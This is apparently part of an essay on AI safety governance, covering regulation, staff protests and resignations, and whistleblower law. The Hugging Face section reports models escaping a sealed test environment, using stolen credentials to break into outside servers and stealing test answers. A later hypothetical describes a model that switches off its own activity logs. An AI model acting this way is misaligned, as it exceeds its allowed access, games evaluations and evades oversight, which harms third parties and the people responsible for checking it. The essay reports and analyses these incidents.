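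If this is right, law and developer ethics support each other. A legal duty to test strengthens a conscientious engineer's position, much as a company's own launch conditions can. Enforcement also depends on her, because an inspector who visits once a year won't notice most of what she sees.

But the evidence comes mostly from interviews, and it shows that staff won resources, not that their products became safer. Deng and colleagues also describe studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where companies already faced privacy and discrimination laws. Many of these companies had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it properly.

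### Objections to regulating AI developers

Critics of regulation worry that companies will comply only on paper, which Deng and colleagues call symbolic compliance. They cite research by Edelman on American employers, who responded to discrimination laws by creating procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where little else had changed. An AI company could likewise publish a long safety framework without changing which models it releases or when.

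Deng and colleagues propose regulating decisions more than documents. A company would have to explain what it did about each risk it found and why it accepted the risks that remained. This would help, but a skilled lawyer can write a persuasive justification for almost any launch. The repeat measurements in Gujarat are a better model where possible, because an auditor can't satisfy them with paperwork.

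Rules can also become outdated. California and New York define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁵ and fall outside both laws. Lawmakers can plan for this. The European Commission can update the EU's threshold without new legislation, and California's SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, although the legislature must still agree to any change.

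Regulators may lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them. New York City's agency found one problem in companies' use of hiring software where state auditors found 17, and frontier models are much more complex than hiring software. But the auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law, which suggests that better enforcement was possible. Governments can also borrow expertise, as Gujarat did from its engineering colleges, or build it, as Britain has with its AI Security Institute. They will have difficulty competing with the salaries that AI companies pay.

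Industry influence may be the hardest of these problems to solve, because companies can shape a law before it takes effect. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, after several large AI companies opposed it. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

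However, companies have even more influence over voluntary rules, since they write those themselves. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to remove its pledge to pause, but it would have to persuade a legislature to remove a legal duty, and its critics would have a chance to object first.

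## Do petitions, refusals and resignations by AI staff change company decisions?

Critics outside an AI company can object when it weakens its safety rules, but its own staff know more and are harder to ignore. Staff can sign a petition, refuse a task or resign. Those who do have already noticed a problem and found the courage to act, so their protests are mainly a test of whether the company decides differently because of them.

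There are no randomised experiments on staff petitions, so the best we can do is ask what staff wanted in each case, how many joined in, what the company did next and what else could explain it. The public cases are also a skewed sample, because people tend to go public after private objections have failed. If a manager drops a bad plan after talking to an engineer, journalists have nothing to report. Public protests may therefore make staff look less influential than they are.

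### Google's drone contract

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with machine learning under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, Google let the contract expire and published AI principles that ruled out surveillance violating international norms and technologies designed to cause harm.

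The protesters made up roughly 5 percent of the workforce, and it is hard to see why Google would have given up the work without them. But the concession was fairly cheap. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $100 billion a year. (Some managers had hoped it would lead to much larger military deals, so Google may have given up more than the price suggests.)

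A much smaller group, nine Google engineers, also got a result that year. They refused to build an air gap, a security feature that separates sensitive data from other networks, because Google needed it to win secret military work. Bloomberg reported that the company postponed the feature. A group this small can influence a company's decision if a project depends on its members and few others can do their job.

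Neither victory was permanent. Google later built an air-gapped cloud service and sold it to governments. In February 2025 it dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* notes. Meanwhile, Palantir and other companies had continued working on Maven. The protest won a policy that lasted nearly seven years, but probably did little to change how the Pentagon analysed drone footage.

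### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff won a bigger victory in November 2023, though it did not obviously make AI safer. The board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had left the board.

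The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, so the directors could have been left with almost no employees. But Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Staff had money at stake too, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

AI staff can evidently help overturn a major decision within days when nearly all of them agree and can leave together. Here they defeated a board whose job was to oversee the company. They could use the same power against a safety measure that threatened the value of their shares.

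### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then negotiated with Google and OpenAI to get the terms Anthropic had rejected. Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which they asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together".

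The signers thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their reasoning is sound in some circumstances. Suppose Google and OpenAI would each rather refuse as long as the other refuses too. If each expects the other to sign the contract, both will sign, and learning the other's real position could prevent this. But the letter revealed the position of some employees, while the people negotiating were executives. An executive who wants the contract whatever the other company does won't change his mind on learning that a rival's engineers object.

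Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. Alphabet had nearly 200,000 employees, so the Google signers were less than 0.1 percent of its workforce, though presumably a larger share of its AI staff. The total later reached almost 1,000. Some signed anonymously, which protected them from their managers but meant they couldn't credibly threaten to leave.

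The companies did not stand together. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of the Pentagon's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified military networks. Google signed its own classified agreement that spring.

Staff may still have influenced the terms of OpenAI's agreement. Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and the company added more explicit wording on surveillance after public criticism. But customers were also angry, and Altman had said before the deal that he shared Anthropic's limits.

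Anthropic's leaders made the most expensive refusal in this dispute. The company lost government business as a result, and a rival offered the Pentagon a substitute almost immediately, so a company that refuses can be as easy to replace as an engineer who does.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment. They escaped to the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face and steal the test answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

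Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They added that society might need to buy time, but that nobody had the means to slow the whole industry deliberately.

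The signers asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The technology would, for example, let an outsider verify that every company had slowed down. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one.

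The list of signatories grew quickly. It had 1,134 names at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. Three former OpenAI researchers said that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. If the company still had fewer than 10,000 employees, at least about 4 percent of its staff had signed.

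### Who was putting pressure on whom?

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. When executives sign a petition along with their staff, we can't treat what the company does next as a concession to the staff.

Staff may still have influenced executives. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, says she coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular, and chief executives were using it by September. But Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI research deliberately, so its leaders didn't need a petition to persuade them.

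If Meta later adopted limits on its own AI development, that would be stronger evidence of staff influence than the same decision at Anthropic, because Meta's chief executive disagreed with some of his own senior staff. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs, calling their discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told *The New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

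Endorsing the petition was easy for OpenAI because it contained no demands on the company. OpenAI also signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison describes that letter, dated four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, as an attempt to prevent government limits on such models. Supporting both is consistent, but slowing frontier development becomes harder as powerful models circulate more freely.

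### Why the signers' companies did not simply slow down

The petition's signers explained that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Anthropic had made much the same argument in February, when it dropped its promise to pause.

The Next Web quotes a critical reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to a junior engineer, who can't stop anything, but somewhat fair to a chief executive. Amodei could at least have promised in July to slow down if named rivals did the same, which would have done Anthropic little harm if they refused. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made a similar point when he signed, saying he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

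Other critics asked why China would wait while American companies slowed down, or suspected the large companies of trying to keep smaller competitors out. The request for an international effort partly addresses the first objection, but the government would still have to get China to agree, which is the hardest part. The suspicion is difficult to test because a sincere safety rule and a self-serving one may have the same wording.

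OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes these pauses as partly a response to growing alarm, including the petition. But a company whose model has just broken into someone else's servers has good reason to stop and investigate even without a petition. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

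In mid-August, Siegler (2026) compared the apparent lull in new releases to the caution flag in a motor race, but noted that no company had formally agreed to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 7 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood, but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act as responsibly.

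Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Their support would have made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

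Five days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Despite the timing, Coxon's resignation may not be why Amodei changed his mind. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that Amodei's essay "isn't necessarily a direct response" to Coxon. Members of Congress were already angry about the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei warned that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives his own reasons for changing his mind, starting with how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He had also signed the July petition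 six weeks before Coxon resigned.

Coxon may therefore have had more effect on when Amodei spoke, and how many people listened, than on what he believed. That could still be important, because a chief executive who has privately favoured a slowdown for months may call for one only when staying silent becomes embarrassing.

The firmest result was Amodei's commitment that Anthropic would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals, so competition doesn't prevent every unilateral safety measure. But letting in a few evaluators burdens a company far less than slowing down would.

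OpenAI also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. This may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Nolan had reported three days before Amodei's essay that the sale was already slipping towards 2027.

Amodei's other proposals depended on governments and other companies. He wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and eventually to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic power in Anthropic.

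In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). By December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring AI progress but not on a speed limit, according to Euronews (*Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?*, 2026). A shared measure would be useful because companies can't keep to a common limit if each measures speed differently, but measurement alone wouldn't slow progress.

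### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it gave no more specific reason.

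The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Policies for such an unusual investigation were still being written at the time, and he says he tried to follow them.
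- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior people supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

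All three deny leaking a story to *The Information* about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the investigation found. Both sides could be partly right. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, and the researchers may have believed they were following them. It would help to know whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way if they shared similar information but hadn't raised safety concerns.

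The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on OpenAI's motive. If staff can't tell which conversations with outside experts are allowed, the cautious ones will have fewer of them. The three warned of this and asked OpenAI to write clear rules, keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, and avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor.

OpenAI had officially endorsed the July petition, so the petition's 394 signers took little obvious risk. Korbak and Balesni had gone further and worked closely with people outside the company. If their account is right, staff may be safest when they protest in ways that cause their employer the least trouble.

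### Leaving or staying

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left at about the same time after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with writing the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error but could no longer rely on it. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster.

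OpenAI replied that it was already tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that week. That decision matched Robinson's advice, but the model had failed the company's own safety tests, which is enough to explain the decision without his resignation.

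The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and loyalty makes them more willing to stay and try. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. OpenAI's staff had that advantage in 2023, and the nine Google engineers may have had it in 2018. But exit can also weaken voice, because, as Hirschman observed, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and fewer people who will complain remain.

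OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. When the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved it almost at once, according to Lawfare. More safety researchers left over the following months, and Fortune (2024) reported that a former colleague believed the departures had decimated their ranks.

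Leike may still have been right to leave. He said his team had been struggling to get enough computing power, so he may have had little influence left to lose. He also took his expertise to Anthropic. In 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee, and Schulman, who had left OpenAI the same year as Leike, signed it while at Thinking Machines.

Outsiders can also learn something from a resignation that they can't learn from an internal complaint. Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, described him as principled and pragmatic, and urged people to take notice when such a person decides that a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside". Resignations become a weaker signal as they become more common, though. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reported public departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February, eight months before Robinson left.

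The effect of a resignation depends largely on what happens to the job afterwards. Suppose a researcher has a 2 percent chance of changing an important decision each year she stays, and a 5 percent chance of changing one by resigning publicly. If she stays for three years, her chance is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent, so staying looks slightly better. But if she resigns and the company replaces her with someone half as effective, her successor has about a 3 percent chance over the same period, which raises the combined chance to about 8 percent. If the company closes her team instead, resigning gives only the original 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a researcher should consider who would replace her as well as how much attention her resignation would get.

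An employee can also publicly support a departing colleague while keeping her own job, as Hubinger and Marks did. This gives the colleague's warning more weight without shrinking the safety team, but it works only if the employer tolerates it. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, current and former AI staff asked to be protected when they raise such concerns.

### Episodes and outcomes

| Episode | What staff wanted | What happened next | Other possible causes |
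|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest, 2018 | An end to the contract and a ban on technology for war | Google let the contract expire and adopted limits, which it loosened in 2025 | The contract was small |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Altman's return and a new board | Altman returned within five days and most directors left | Pressure from Microsoft and other investors |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | A joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI and Google signed military agreements | Customers' anger may explain OpenAI's added limits |
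| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and by December agreed on measuring progress but not on a limit | Executives already agreed, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed them |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | More responsible development | Company leaders called for a slowdown, and two promised access for outside evaluators | The break-in, anger in Congress and Amodei's earlier views |
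| Letter from three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | Outside evaluators, models that people can monitor and clear rules for staff | OpenAI defended the dismissals | The two sides dispute why OpenAI dismissed them |
| Robinson's resignation, October 2026 | Safeguards like those at nuclear plants | OpenAI pointed to improvements in security and testing | The improvements were already under way |

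## Do protections and rewards for whistleblowers work?

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Reporting a danger alone is much riskier than signing a petition with a thousand colleagues. Whistleblowing depends on individual conscience, because someone has to decide to speak, but the law and her employer largely determine how much she risks by speaking. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by banning retaliation, or compensate for it with a reward. In finance, there is better evidence that rewards work than that protection does, but the new AI laws offer only protection.

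### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company itself, employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, 7 percent.

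The researchers also tested whether money encourages employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Healthcare workers are more likely to qualify because the government pays for much of American healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. But the study included only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare workers may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

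There is less evidence that protecting whistleblowers works without also paying them. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned retaliation against people who report fraud at listed companies. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the ban had any effect, but they had so few cases that they could easily have missed an effect.

Eighty-two percent of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way. Auditors had a financial reason to stay quiet, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did before the reform.

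### Payments under the False Claims Act

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a later study, had far more cases and a stronger design. It examined more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court rulings increased the potential rewards in some parts of the country but not others, which created a natural experiment.

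After such a ruling, whistleblowers in the affected districts filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits, and the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average lawsuit. The share of lawsuits that the department joined rose by about 3 percent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims.

According to the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, employers fired more than a third of them and retaliated against all but 21 percent. Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Ten years later, the whistleblowers' incomes were still 7 to 9 percent lower, a loss of up to $6,500 a year. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of that size for 21 years.

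That comparison is probably too optimistic. The researchers estimated income from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood, so someone who lost a good job but kept her house would appear to have lost no income. The average payment also obscures the risk of getting nothing. In an earlier version of the study, Dey and colleagues (2019) reported that only 30 percent of lawsuits settled. If the others paid nothing, an average of $140,000 means about $470,000 for three in ten whistleblowers and nothing for the rest.

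The public seems to gain much more than the whistleblowers do. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) studied four groups of successful whistleblower lawsuits about Medicare, the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. He compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on other treatments that had previously followed a similar trend. The lawsuits recovered $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimates that they saved another $18.9 billion over five years by deterring similar claims. These were among the largest successful cases, so the average lawsuit surely achieves less. Some of the savings could have come from doctors giving up legitimate treatments, although Leder-Luis found no sign of harm to patients in the one procedure he checked.

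### Did Dodd-Frank reduce accounting fraud?

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC has since 2011 paid whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The law covered all listed companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group, so Berger and Lee used companies that were already exposed to similar state laws. Some states rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include accounting fraud at a company whose shares the state pension fund owned. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for those companies than for others.

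According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, Berger and Lee studied more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. They found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. If 112 of every 1,000 large companies were committing fraud, as one rough estimate suggests, a 17 percent reduction would lower that number to 93.

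The probability is estimated from warning signs in a company's accounts, not from observed frauds, so it would also fall if managers learned to hide fraud better. Still, Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found less reporting fraud after the programme began, and *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) reports that companies misreported less for at least two years after an employee's allegations.

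Few people who send the SEC a tip receive money. In its first ten years, the SEC's whistleblower programme received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people, about one for every 240 tips. Those people received an average of roughly $5 million each.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, he risked about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. That sum is 14 times the expected reward under the False Claims Act, so rewards of that size would offset little of the financial risk for many AI staff.

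After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. It also released former employees from the promise, unless it had made the same promise to them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes fail. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

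### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October and revised it in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the revised version bans retaliation and affirms employees' right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's Attorney General. Employees can also use an anonymous hotline. Confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

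For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features, giving a zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the other five averaged above 1. None of the nine got any credit for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking how many people suffer retaliation after a report.

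A California law may already have improved OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no set timelines for handling reports. California then began to require monthly updates, and by the following summer OpenAI had full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months.

But a good policy does not guarantee good treatment. Meta's score was close to the leaders', yet the company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated an agreement she signed when she left, the kind of agreement the "Right to Warn" signers objected to.

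### What the law protects

The table compares two sets of rules in force with the main American proposal, as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, suppliers' staff and people who help them | Employees and some contractors |
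| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they can tell | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, the state Attorney General and federal authorities | The employer or authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | The employer, federal authorities and Congress |
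| Main remedies | Court orders to stop retaliation, and legal fees | Compensation and temporary protection while a case continues | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies must remind staff of their rights every year and send summaries of reports to directors every quarter. A senior manager would therefore find it harder to suppress a warning.

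The federal bill had not left committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it might not protect evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53.

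### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an employee of a large Californian AI company discovers that a model it sells sometimes switches off its own activity logs. She thinks the model could carry out a major cyberattack before anyone noticed. Her managers read her report and decide to do nothing. The company's published safety framework doesn't mention logs, so the company hasn't violated the framework or any American law.

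California's SB 53 protects an employee whose job includes assessing catastrophic risks when she reports one to her manager or the Attorney General. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who trains the model and notices the same danger probably wouldn't be protected, because managing risk isn't his job. The state's general whistleblower law protects him only if he reports something he believes is illegal.

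Under the European rules, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act. That may not be difficult, because the Act requires companies to reduce serious risks, and ignoring her report could itself be a breach. But if the company had investigated the fault properly and judged the remaining risk acceptable, she would only be disagreeing with its judgment. She might also struggle to use European law against an employer in California.

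The proposed federal law would protect both her and the engineer, because it covers failures to respond to a substantial danger and does not depend on a person's job. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy also covers credible safety concerns when no rule has been broken. But an employer decides for itself whether it has followed its own policy.

None of these regimes would pay her. She could seek a reward under existing law only if the company had deceived investors or a government customer about the fault. Giving whistleblowers a share of AI fines would not solve this, because a company can't be fined for a danger that breaks no law. Even if a company did break the law, 10 to 30 percent of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Ten percent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million, more than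 anyone needs as encouragement to report. A fixed payment for reports that lead to a serious fault being fixed might work better, but nobody has tested one.

### Leaks, false alarms and damaged trust

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and OpenAI cites national security as a reason for its ban on revealing trade secrets. But a law can protect reports to officials without protecting leaks to newspapers. Lawsuits under the False Claims Act stay secret while the Justice Department investigates, and SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the press.

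Staff will use official channels only if they trust them. AIWI collected sixteen cases, spanning about a year, in which insiders raised concerns about AI anonymously through journalists. It chose these from a larger set, so they don't show how common such leaks are. Some of these people might have gone to a regulator if they had expected it to act. Anonymous sources also risk being identified. In one case, according to AIWI, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and emails to identify who could have leaked a story.

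False alarms are a more serious objection to rewards. David Ogden, a lawyer who defends companies in whistleblower cases, argues in PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* that most False Claims Act cases fail because so many have no merit. The low settlement rate partly supports him. However, Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards slightly increased the share of cases that settled, and Dyck and colleagues found proportionally fewer frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than elsewhere. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was true, since companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial, but these results make it unlikely that rewards attract large numbers of baseless claims.

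The share of false alarms is also a poor measure of whether a system is worthwhile. Suppose an AI regulator receives 50 reports a year, of which 5 reveal a real danger. A reward raises the total to 100, of which 8 are real. The share of useful reports falls from 10 to 8 percent, but the regulator learns of three more dangers. If each false alarm takes a week to investigate, the extra 47 take one investigator about a working year. That would be worthwhile if any of the three dangers was serious, provided the regulator has enough skilled people to tell which reports are real.

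Rewards and legal protection could also damage trust inside a company. Managers may keep safety staff out of sensitive meetings, and engineers may stop writing down doubts that a colleague could later send to a regulator. If staff go straight to the authorities, the company loses the chance to fix a problem quickly. However, Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the matter internally. They could not study complaints that never reached a court, and nobody seems to have measured whether engineers become less candid. Companies could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share and with whom, as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 asked it to do.

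## Should AI safety effort go to individuals, companies or law?

A whistleblower needs the courage to speak, an employer that does not punish her for it, and a regulator that can act on her report. Anyone with time or money to spend on AI safety has to choose which of these to improve. Some people want to make AI development a licensed profession. Others want to place careful people inside frontier AI companies, change how companies make decisions, or set legal rules for every company. Few people support only one of these proposals, but the proposals compete for the same talent and political attention.

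### Licensing AI developers

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published principles for AI ethics, and many of these closely resembled the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubted that they would work as well outside medicine, for four reasons:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and the law obliges them to serve the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies answer mainly to shareholders.
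- Medicine has centuries of experience of what a good doctor does, and it has revised its standards after its worst failures. AI developers come from many fields with no such shared history.
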